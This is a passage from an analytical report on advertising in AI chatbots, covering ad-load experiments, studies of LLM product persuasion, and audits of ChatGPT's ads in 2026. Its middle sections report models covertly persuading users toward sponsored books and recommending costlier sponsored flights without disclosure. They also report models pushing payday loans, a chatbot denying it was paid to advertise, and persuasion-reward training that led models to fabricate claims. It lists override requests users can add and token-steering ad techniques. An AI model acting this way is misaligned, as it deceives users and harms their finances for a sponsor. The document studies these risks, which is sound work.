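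Suppose the long-term group clicks on 1.8% of the ads and the newcomers click on 2%. Blindness has then reduced Google's clicks by 10%. If the new ads had raised clicks by 8% at first, Google would now get about 3% fewer clicks than before the change, even if no users had left.

In ten such tests, users' habits changed quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly following this curve:

*blindness after t days = final blindness × (1 − e^(−kt))*

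The learning rate *k* was about the same in all ten, so Google could estimate how much a group would eventually learn without waiting for it to finish. If half of the learning took 60 days, for example, a two-week test would measure 15% of the total and a 90-day test 65%.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that ad blindness, a learned tendency to ignore ads, depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Good ads made people more willing to click. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. On phones the long-term effects were so strong that Google cut the number of search ads by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and O'Brien say was good for both users and the business.

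In this case, better measurement led to fewer ads, although the account comes from Google's own staff and gives no revenue figures. Google has also increased the number of ads it shows. Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* examined a large rise in ad impressions on phones and attributed some of it to a third text ad on certain searches.

When users learn to ignore ads, a company has a reason to improve its ads, but also a reason to make them harder to recognize. Google improved its ads, and it also made its ad labels less noticeable during the 2010s.

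### Facebook users without ads

Facebook has kept a random group of users free of ads for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this group, 0.5% of users according to an earlier draft of the paper, valued Facebook more than users who saw ads. They measured how much money people would need to give up Facebook, and made real offers of money for deactivating accounts so that participants had a reason to answer honestly. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in this amount between people with and without ads.

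Ads could still do harm despite a null result like this. Suppose people want $40 a month to give up Facebook, and the study can reliably detect a difference of $4. A loss of $2 a month per person could then go undetected, and for a billion users that would come to $24 billion a year. But the sample was large enough that a big loss for the typical user is unlikely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either ads bother people little or their benefits, such as helping people find products, make up for the annoyance.

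The study also leaves out some possible harms. It surveyed people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had already driven away. People who leave would probably lose mainly contact with friends, which is the same with or without ads. If Facebook designed its feed to keep people scrolling past ads, the ad-free group probably saw much the same feed. The comparison therefore measures the effect of seeing ads but misses how relying on ad revenue affects the rest of the product. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and the ad-free group still saw a few ads.

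Researchers outside Meta found something similar. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension that either hid most ads or replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones. Hiding 82% of the ads increased time on Facebook by only 6%. Removing the targeting sharply reduced ad clicks and made people use Facebook less in the long run, which supports the platforms' claim that relevant ads are better for users than irrelevant ones.

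### Can more prominent ads help people?

*Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) reports a two-month test that a large US search engine ran on 3.3 million people in 2017. Half saw the usual pages. For the other half, the search engine raised the score an ad needed to appear above or among the unpaid results, which moved some ads to the side of the page. People with the usual pages therefore saw about 20% more ads in the main column (1.00 per search instead of 0.83).

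People shown the more prominent ads clicked on more ads and searched slightly more. The increase in searches was 0.55% without the most extreme users and 2.47% with them, and it continued after the test ended. Sahni and Zhang think the ads filled gaps in the unpaid results. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it, and new sites have few links. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. Ads could help a new running shop reach people this way, and they might do the same in a chatbot whose answers rely on older or better-known sources.

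More searching can also mean that people aren't finding what they want. To test this, Sahni and Zhang looked at users who had previously searched for a rival search engine and so should have been the quickest to leave. These users searched about 2.5% more when ads were more prominent, but they made up only 1.5% of the sample, and the estimated effect on everyone else was almost exactly zero. The experiment is good evidence that a few more ads drove hardly anyone away, but weaker evidence that most people benefited. It also included few frequent users, and half of the people shown the usual pages made no more than two searches during the test. In *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads. (You Might Be Surprised.)* (Kinni, 2024), Sahni says that search ads "on the whole, can be a positive for users", but that not all of them are good.

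*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a more recent test at an Android app store with more than 70% of the market in an Asian country. For 66 days, the store showed each of more than 5 million people a fixed number of ads, from one to six, above its search results. Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%, but people installed up to 5% fewer apps through search, and daily engagement fell by up to 2.2%. People also searched up to 3% more, probably wasting effort, since they installed fewer apps. Whether a rise in searches is a good sign therefore depends on the company.

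Extra ads earned a lot on searches where ads often led to an installation, but nothing on searches where they rarely did. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan therefore built a system that uses recent revenue and installations to choose the number of ads for each search. Over 22 days, the system earned as much as always showing five ads, with about 3% more installations.

The new system still showed an average of 3.1 ads per search, up from one before the research began. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the prediction about conversion tracking. The company used better data to remove ads where they were useless, but also to add them where they would be profitable. A store that gave installations more weight relative to revenue could have used the same system to show fewer ads.

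### Why the results differ

The table puts the results on a common scale by estimating the effect of 10% more ads. This assumes that each extra ad has the same effect, which is doubtful, especially for the app store.

| Service | Change in ads | Change in use | Per 10% more ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | One more per hour (28%) | Listening −2.1% | −0.7% to −0.8% |
| Facebook, with the extension | 82% hidden | Time +6% | −0.7% |
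| US search engine | 20% more in the main column | Searches +0.55% | +0.3% |
| App store | Six instead of one | Installations −5% | −0.1% |

Responses vary partly because the ads differ. A Pandora ad stops the music and has nothing to do with the song, while a search ad relates to what the user searched for and is easy to skip. ChatGPT's ad box is more like a search ad, but it sits below the answer, so it doesn't push anything useful down the page as the ads in the search tests did. An ad in the middle of an answer would be more like Pandora's interruptions.

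All of these effects are small. In the earlier invented example, adding an 11th ad was profitable unless it drove away about 9% of users, or 5% if the company also hoped to sell them subscriptions. None of these services lost as much as 1% of its use per 10% increase in ads. If chatbot users react in the same way, the risk of losing them will do little to stop a company from adding ads.

People may react weakly because the ads do them little harm or because they have nowhere else to go. The app store dominated its market, and Facebook users who quit would have to leave their friends behind. But people also reacted weakly to ads on Pandora, which had plenty of competitors, and on a search engine, which is easy to switch, so a lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation. People may react more strongly to ads in a chatbot because they rely on its advice. If they suspect that a shoe recommendation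 was paid for, they may also begin to doubt the chatbot's medical advice, whereas disliking a radio ad doesn't stop them from enjoying the next song.

### What a chatbot company would have to measure

No chatbot company appears to have published an experiment that varies the number of ads. OpenAI could run a better one than Google did, because its users log in and it can follow the same person across devices. The experiment would need several groups that see different numbers of ads, including one that sees none, and each user would have to stay in the same group throughout. The earlier experiments suggest what to measure and for how long.

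| Measure | What it would detect | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks when all groups see the same ads | Ads blindness | About 3 months |
| New subscriptions | People paying to avoid ads | Up to 6 months |
| Days of use and departures | Slow loss of users | At least 12 to 15 months |
| Ratings of answers by people who don't know which model wrote them | Advice that leans toward buying | Before each new model |

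ChatGPT has enough users to detect even a small loss of users caused by extra ads. Suppose 80% of users would normally still be active after a year, and extra ads reduce this to 79.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company needs about 160,000 people in each group, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. If only a third of the loss appeared in the first month, a one-month test would need nine times as many people, which ChatGPT also has. But the company would then estimate the loss at a third of its true size, however many people it tested.

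Time is the bigger obstacle. Ads first appeared in ChatGPT ten months ago, so even if OpenAI had kept a group of users free of ads from the start, it could have compared them with other users for only that long. At Pandora, the effect was still growing after ten months.

A company can use the results of ad experiments to spare people who hate ads or to identify people who will tolerate more of them. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) describes how Snap, the owner of Snapchat, withholds certain kinds of ads from some groups of users to estimate how strongly each person reacts to those ads. Snap's models score hundreds of millions of users every week, and the company can consider the scores when it chooses an ad.

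Comparing users who see ads with an ad-free group can't reveal every kind of harm, because both groups talk to the same model. If OpenAI chose a new model partly because its answers led to more ad clicks, both groups would get the worse advice and the comparison would show no difference. The last row of the table therefore calls for rating the answers of each version the company considers releasing.

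## What happens when the chatbot itself promotes products?

OpenAI sells ChatGPT's ads as separate from the answer. A shoe retailer can buy an ad below ChatGPT's advice but can't pay to change the advice. Several groups of researchers have built or tested chatbots that promote products in their answers. Their experiments show what could happen if a company wanted its chatbot to sell products, not what happens in ChatGPT now.

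### Placement and persuasion

The best evidence on real choices comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so these were on average as good as the rest, and no publisher had paid for them. They ran two experiments and preregistered both, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data.

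Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page, and the other four used a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | At the top of each page, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | First in the row of suggestions, with the catalog's own description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
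| Persuasive chat | The model had instructions to talk people into them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chat with labels | The same, plus a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Covert persuasive chat | The model had instructions to persuade without letting it show | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

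Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. The rate was barely higher with the search page, and the neutral chatbot did not do significantly better than the search page. The rate rose sharply when the researchers told the model to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly, so most good language models can probably do this.

This result gives some support to OpenAI's design, because people choose a paid product only slightly more often than by chance when the chatbot describes it neutrally. The danger comes from responses written to persuade people to choose the product.

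The models promoted sponsored books partly by praising them and partly by neglecting the others. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they were much more likely to connect it to the reader's tastes. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat phrase, but they rarely made outright false claims. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about or neglected the other books more. This is only a correlation, because each model selected its own tactics during the conversation.

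A chatbot could do the same to the runner without saying anything untrue. It could explain at length why the sponsor's shoe suits a first half marathon, but say only that a rival shoe runs narrow.

### Did people want the books?

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version, and none of the differences was significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion genuinely convinced people, since those who had been talked into a book valued it about as much as those who had found one themselves.

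That claim seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, but in every version more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so most were not very attached to their choice, whatever had influenced it.

The result does show that persuasion changed which books people took, not how many people wanted one. If 35% of people keep their book in every version, and they keep sponsored books as often as others, the search page sells about 8 sponsored books per 100 shoppers and the persuasive chatbot sells about 21. Both sell 35 books in total, so the sponsors' extra sales are sales that other publishers lose.

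An advertiser that tested such a chatbot with a holdout group would find that the ads work, because the chatbot did cause the extra sales, but the test wouldn't show whether the buyers got a better book.

The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions and by 3.2 points in the neutral chat, and hardly changed for the search page. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it.

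The experiment covered only one session with one cheap kind of product, and people may be harder to persuade when they are spending hundreds of dollars of their own money. But the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser would try to reach people likely to enjoy its book, which could make persuasion more effective.

### Labels and hidden ads

With the labels and the warning, the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. This difference was not statistically significant, and given the margin of error, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers ran the labeled version two weeks after the unlabeled one, with different participants. But even a fall of 12 points would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

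The detection score with labels was 35.1%, which is surprisingly low for people who had received a warning. This may be because the survey asked about bias, and someone can see that a book is sponsored and still think the chatbot's advice about it is honest.

The covert version is the most worrying for users. It was less effective than open persuasion, but nearly twice as many people chose sponsored books with it as with the search page, and only 14.6% of its users reported any bias. A company worried about its reputation might accept fewer sales to make fewer users suspicious.

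People may prefer answers with hidden ads. In *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a weekend away or a diet. Some got no ads, some got unlabeled ads in the text of the replies, and some got the same kind of ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, people found it more helpful with unlabeled ads than with none. Only about half of those who got the label noticed it.

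An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), suggests that one reason for the preference is that some participants mistook the product links for sources, so the ads made the answers look better researched. Each group had only about 30 people, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

The answers were not actually better. On six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding, the version with ads scored two to three points lower on two and about the same on the other four. One participant, a teacher, asked for help with a cover letter, and the reply included a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, a design tool the chatbot was advertising. Another asked whether someone was paying the chatbot to advertise, and the reply was no. Once participants learned about the ads, many called them manipulative.

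A company that judged this chatbot by its users' ratings would have concluded that the ads improved it. Blind ratings are therefore a weaker safeguard than they seem. Raters can't detect advice that favors a sponsor unless they know which products the chatbot left out.

### A flight at twice the price

In the book experiment, a sponsored book was as good as any other, so it is hard to say how much the persuasion harmed anyone. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the harm is obvious. They had 23 models act as travel-booking assistants, with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) that suggested favoring certain airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. The users were fictional, so the study measures what models recommend, not what people buy.

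Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the better-known models, the rates were 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models recommended the expensive flight more often to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

Some of this behavior arises because developers train models to follow an operator's instructions, and a travel site's own assistant may reasonably mention its partners. The site's customers would still want to know about the sponsorship. When a user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. They didn't lie about prices, flight times or stopovers.

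The results were worse for a user in serious financial trouble who asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit." Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, but the other nine models in this test did at least 60% of the time.

The differences between models suggest that developers can train a model to resist such instructions. Better instructions help less reliably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often. All these models are older than those most people use now, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

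### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with two older OpenAI models and ten models whose weights anyone can download. Faults in their code made their first results seem to contradict those of Wu and colleagues. For example, they used another language model to classify the replies but set its output limit too low for it to finish. It labeled almost every reply "unclear", so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%.

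The main findings held after the researchers fixed these faults. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. However, the rate depended heavily on which model classified the replies, so all percentages of this kind are less precise than they look. For the same 1,000 replies, three classifiers gave 47%, 65% and 71%.

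Maier and colleagues then tried adding a short request to the user's message.

| What the user adds | Expensive flight, ten downloadable models | Expensive flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and be my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
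| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table request nearly eliminated the problem, with little difference between classifiers. But the request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which more or less gives the model the answer. Running shoes are harder because the cheapest pair may be the wrong one, and a chatbot that favors a sponsor could choose which features to put in the table.

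Asking the model to disregard sponsors worked almost as well without mentioning price. But the user has to suspect there are sponsors, and in the book experiment fewer than a quarter of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. The request works because the favoritism comes from an instruction in the prompt, which a later instruction can override. If a company had trained the preference into the model, there would be no such instruction to override.

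Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. The ten downloadable models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted these replies by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so they would also have counted a reply that warned against such loans. They checked 30 replies and judged this error to be rare, but 30 is too few to be sure.

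They did not test the table request on loans, but they argue that it wouldn't help because someone in financial distress can't shop around. This is a guess, and a table of interest rates might help such a person a great deal. They also argue that safety training is the only remaining protection, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever recommended the lenders.

### How to sell part of an answer

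In all of these experiments, somebody wrote the promotion into the model's instructions. Other researchers are working on how a company could sell thousands of competing advertisers influence over a chatbot's answers.

The most cautious design, described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, does not change the chatbot's answer. The chatbot first writes its reply without ads, and an auction then places finished, clearly marked ads between the sentences. Advertisers bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the conversation, and the chatbot company can check each ad in advance. With 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions, the auction took 1.25 seconds on a laptop. One of the researchers works at Alibaba, which runs some of China's largest shopping sites, so the interest in this design is partly commercial.

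Users may dislike even this version. The same paper reports a survey of 48 people, in which 31 called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and only two called them acceptable.

*GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared instructing a model to include ads in its answer with inserting the ads after the answer was written. On travel, recipe and software questions, answers with ads inserted afterwards scored about 80 out of 100 for accuracy and about 70 for trust, compared with 62 and 55 when the model was instructed to include them. Language models gave these scores, and human raters largely agreed. But in a test based on product searches, instructing the model to include ads got more estimated clicks. It also used about half as much generated text, which makes it cheaper. A company that looked only at clicks and computing costs would therefore choose the method that scored lower for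 accuracy and trust.

Other designs change the probabilities with which the model picks each next token. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, raise the probability of tokens that would complete a sponsor's name or phrase once the model has begun it. If the token originally had probability *p* and the system adds a push of strength *b*, its new probability is:

*p × eᵇ ÷ (p × eᵇ + 1 − p)*

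For example, a push of 1 raises a 10% probability to 23%, and a push of 2 raises it to 45%. A small trained program controls how hard the push is and when it stops. Training rewards the program for mentioning sponsors, with each phrase weighted by its assigned commercial value, and for staying close to what the model would otherwise have written.

In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for the artificial neurons most closely associated with each brand, such as a hotel chain. An advertiser then chooses from a menu how many of its brand's neurons the system should amplify, and pays more for a stronger effect. The system sets prices to balance revenue against estimated answer quality, which could in principle discourage the most aggressive ads. But a language model estimates both the quality and the clicks, so nobody knows yet how real users would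 respond.

These are prototypes, and there is no sign that a major chatbot uses them. But they show that a company wanting to put ads inside answers could now choose from several methods besides writing a prompt.

### Persuasive wording that nobody wrote

If a company tells its chatbot to push sponsored shoes, the instruction exists somewhere, and an employee can leak it or a court can demand it. Conversion data could produce similar behavior without any such instruction:

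1. The chatbot answers many shopping questions, with small differences in wording.
2. Retailers report which of the users bought something.
3. The company trains the model to make wording that led to sales more likely.
4. The new model answers more questions, and the process repeats.

Suppose some answers tell runners that their old shoes are probably good for another 200 miles, and others tell them that many people buy a fresh pair before a race. Suppose also that 2% of people buy shoes after the first answer and 3% after the second. The company needs only about 3,800 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a chatbot with a billion users has far more than that. The training would favor the second answer even if nobody at the company had read it.

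This would be a different kind of influence from the one in the flight experiments. Maier and colleagues varied the booking site's commission and found that it made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's recommendations. For a user with $50,000, the model recommended the expensive flight 78% of the time at a 1% commission and 82% at a 20% commission. Training that rewards revenue is designed to make a model pursue money, which a prompt that mentions money doesn't necessarily do.

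There is good evidence for part of this process. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two small models with a reward that counted only how far they changed a simulated listener's beliefs. The larger model's average effect on a stubborn listener rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Both models also began to make things up, which the reward did nothing to discourage. In one set of tests, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 steps of training.

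*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also found that such training made a small model more persuasive. The model was trained to persuade only one other language model, but it became better at persuading different ones too, so it had learned something more general than that one model's weaknesses. It was still less persuasive than the best large models, which had not had this training.

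Both studies rewarded changes in belief, and neither used purchases by real people. Sales are harder to learn from because every practice game ends with a measurable change in belief, while perhaps only one shopping conversation in 50 leads to a purchase, often days later and partly for other reasons. A false claim can also lead to returns and angry customers, which the company could count against the model.

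Penalizing false claims would not be enough, though. The models in the book experiment rarely made any, and they still got most people to choose a sponsored book. A system that learned from sales could learn on its own to praise the alternatives only faintly.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026), subtitled a "Benchmark and Randomized Field Evidence", comes closer to real commerce and concerns a sales agent trained on commercial conversations. However, learning from sales conversations is not necessarily the same as receiving a reward for each sale. It remains a plausible prediction that a general chatbot would learn from purchases that advertisers report and then change its advice to real users, but none of the experiments on books, flights or beliefs tested that whole process.

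If ChatGPT starts promoting products itself, it may do so first in the introductions to ads, which a separate model writes, rather than in its answers. OpenAI could reward that model for sales without breaking its promise to keep ads out of the answers, though it has not said that it does this. An introduction that sounds like advice would probably sell more than a neutral one, so a model trained on sales would learn to write introductions that sound like advice.

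## Have chatbots with ads become worse so far?

ChatGPT's users see more kinds of ads than they did in February, and some ads are unrelated to what they asked. Outside researchers have not shown that advertisers influence the answers, but their tests could detect only fairly crude influence. OpenAI has released too little of its own data to settle the question.

OpenAI made its promises in two posts, on January 16 and February 9, 2026. The table compares them with its practice in December.

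| Promise | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads don't influence answers | Apparently kept, but poorly tested |
| Ads are separate and labeled | Kept |
| Advertisers never see conversations | Apparently kept |
| Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks | Narrowed |
| Users can turn off personalization or avoid ads altogether | Kept, at a price |
| No ads for users under 18 | Still the policy, but untested by outsiders |
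| No ads near health, mental health or politics during the test | Overtaken, at least for shopping questions about health |

### New kinds of ads

The first ads had a headline, a line or two of text, a small image and a link. Around May, OpenAI began testing a larger image and an optional button with words such as "shop now", according to Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT*. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds Overview Tab, Suggested Ad Drafts, and Refreshed Ad Card Format* describes a summer redesign that was more compact but gave pictures more room.

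In August, Modern Retail (2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing product carousels, which show several products side by side in one ad. OpenAI takes the products from the retailer's catalog and decides whether to show one or several. A runner who used to see one pair of shoes below the answer may now see several.

On October 5, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. By November 10, the ads were live for image requests. In *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads*, Schwartz (2026) described asking for a picture and seeing an ad headed "Here's an ad while we create your image," which disappeared when the picture was ready. Such an ad is only a small inconvenience, because users would have been waiting anyway. But OpenAI now earns money from the wait, so it has slightly less reason to shorten it.

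Users can see all of these changes, but they are unlikely to notice three others.

OpenAI published terms for uploading customer data around June 17, and by mid-July advertisers could use these customer lists to target ads. A shoe shop can now show ads to people who bought from it last year. Those people may think they saw the ad by coincidence.

OpenAI can also rewrite ads. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (October 21, 2026), it can edit headlines, resize images, translate text and change where links lead to make ads more relevant. In the summer, its tool for drafting ads had only reused material from the advertiser's website, according to TechWyse. Now "Cushioned running shoes" could presumably become "Shoes for your first half marathon", and a runner who saw the ad would not know that OpenAI had written the headline.

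Finally, OpenAI is bringing in more advertisers through other companies. In November, The Information reported deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused ad space, citing three people familiar with them. Users would notice only that more answers come with an ad. The ads could become more relevant, because OpenAI would have more to choose from, or less relevant, if OpenAI filled spaces it had previously left empty for lack of a good match.

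### How often ads appear

Three marketing companies have counted ads in ChatGPT. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, gives figures from Evertune, which sells an AI marketing platform. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports a test by SE Ranking, which makes search-tracking software. Seer Interactive, an agency that tracks questions relevant to its clients' businesses, published its count in *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

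| Count | Date in 2026 | Answers examined | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | June | More than 400,000, in 12 categories | 13% |
| Deda | July 23 | 50,006, all to commercial questions | 26% |
| Seer Interactive | June 9 | Answers to clients' tracked questions | 38% |
| Seer Interactive | Late July | Answers to clients' tracked questions | 77% |

The rows don't form a trend, because each company asked different questions. Only Seer Interactive measured a change over time, and its figures are inconsistent. It first gave the June share as 7.1% and later corrected it to 38%. It also describes a rise of 34 percentage points, but a rise from 38% to 77% is 39 points. Ads probably did become more common in its sample, but many of its clients sell business software, so the sample probably doesn't reflect what most people ask ChatGPT about.

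*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an academic audit published in August, found far fewer ads. Emma Lurie and three colleagues set up 91 simulated accounts. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than 3 per 100, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

By the earlier figures, an ordinary user sends about 26 messages a week, 20% of them with direct commercial intent. That user would see roughly one or two ads a week if ads appear with 26% of the commercial messages, or three or four if they appear with 13% of all messages. Both estimates for the summer are well below the 32 ads a week calculated earlier for OpenAI's 2030 target. They don't cover the autumn, when OpenAI added the image ads and the deals to fill empty space.

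### Ads for the wrong thing

Irrelevant ads are the clearest flaw that outsiders have measured. Deda's team compared the meaning of each ad with the question above it and with questions picked at random. About 14% of the ads matched their own question no better than a random one. For example, someone looking for a dating app saw an ad for Quince, which sells clothes and jewelry, and someone who wanted a newspaper subscription saw one for a Texas electricity company.

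In November, one user saw a pet-food ad while waiting for an image. He told Schwartz that his conversation had nothing to do with dogs, so the ad may be another example. But ChatGPT can also use past chats to choose ads, so an ad unrelated to the current conversation may still be relevant to the user.

Seer Interactive scored the relevance of ads on a scale from 1 to 5. During July, the share of ads with no meaningful connection to the answer fell from 22% to 4%, but the share that was clearly on topic also fell, from 50% to 38%, and the average score fell from 3.39 to 3.29. The agency calls this an improvement, which it is if the worst ads annoy people most.

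A shortage of suitable advertisers may explain some of the mismatches. Deda found only 1,159 advertisers, and a few of them dominated whole subjects. The meal-delivery company Hungryroot had 80% of the food ads, and the comparison site BestMoney led in pets as well as insurance. OpenAI has gained many more advertisers since then, so the matching may have improved.

### Has advertising changed the answers?

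OpenAI has kept its promise on labels and placement. All the ads in Deda's sample appeared below the answer, and Lurie and her colleagues also found them clearly separated from the chatbot's text. The image ads appear without a written answer, but their heading makes it obvious that they are ads.

It is harder to check whether advertisers influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers' names rarely appear in the answers above their ads, which suggests that OpenAI isn't simply selling mentions. Deda found the advertiser's name in 4.4% of those answers and its website among the sources in 3.6%. Seer Interactive's figures were similar, at 5.4% and 3.3%. The ad often competes with the answer. Under answers about one brand, Seer saw a rival's ad inviting users to try the rival instead.

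These low figures rule out the blatant sale of recommendations, but not a small bias, because neither company measured how often ChatGPT would have named the same companies if they had not advertised. If it would have named them in 2% of answers, for example, then 4.4% would mean that advertising had more than doubled their mentions.

Researchers could measure the effect of ads on answers by asking the same questions from two sets of free accounts, one with ads and one with ads turned off. They would need to ask each question many times, because *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice from chatbots, found that repeating a request changed which products they recommended. In the same audit, ChatGPT's ordinary interface and its programming interface shared only 12% of the websites they displayed when given identical questions moments apart. Researchers would therefore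 learn little about what ordinary users see by testing through the programming interface, even though it is easier to automate.

If advertisers normally appear in 4% of answers, the researchers would need about 6,700 answers from each set of accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. Detecting a rise to 8% would take only about 550. Samples of this size are feasible, since Lurie and her colleagues collected many times more conversations.

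Even this test would miss a change in the model itself, because both sets of accounts would use the same model. Comparing answers from before and after the change could reveal it, but other updates would make the result hard to interpret. In *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* (2026), the agency Seer Interactive noted that ChatGPT's treatment of brands began to shift on December 1, 2025, and called this a "smoking gun". But the timing is its main evidence, and OpenAI updates ChatGPT for many reasons. The shift also began ten weeks before the first ad ran. OpenAI could have been preparing for advertisers or improving its search results.

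NYU Stern points out that users can't check for subtle favoritism without access to OpenAI's training data and methods. Any favoritism would matter more in ChatGPT than in some of its rivals, because ChatGPT states a personal preference more often, and someone shopping for running shoes is more likely to act on "I'd buy this pair" than on a list of five. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* found that, among answers that recommended products, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. These figures don't suggest that anyone paid for the preference.

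### Privacy and control

OpenAI promised in January never to sell user data. In February it promised that advertisers would not have access to chats, memories or personal details, and would receive only aggregate information such as the number of views or clicks. There is no public evidence that it sells user data or has given advertisers anyone's conversations.

OpenAI's promise to share only aggregate data with advertisers has weakened. When it introduced its measurement tools in May, OpenAI repeated that they would not share conversations or personal details with advertisers. But it also changed its privacy policy that month to allow sharing "limited user data" with marketers for targeting and measurement, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions*, which doesn't specify which data. The retargeting of people who have seen a ChatGPT ad, described earlier,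 is also hard to reconcile with sharing only totals.

In its February post, OpenAI said it chose ads using the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. It now also uses customer lists from advertisers and, in some campaigns, their reports of purchases. None of this reveals a chat to the shoe shop, so OpenAI can say that it has kept its main promise. But a user who relied on the February post would have an incomplete idea of why an ad appeared.

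OpenAI also promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". A customer list can be very narrow. For example, a clinic could upload its patients' addresses, unless OpenAI's rules prevented this. One possible guardrail is a minimum list size, which would stop an advertiser from singling out a handful of people.

Users still have the controls that OpenAI promised. They can dismiss ads, delete their ad data and turn off personalization. The Plus, Pro and business plans still have no ads. Free users can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages if they do. That option was only for the free plan, so Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month in the United States, have to upgrade to a more expensive plan to avoid ads.

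### Health, politics and children

In January, OpenAI said that ads would not be eligible to appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" during its test. In February, it said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature," which could allow it to change this restriction later.

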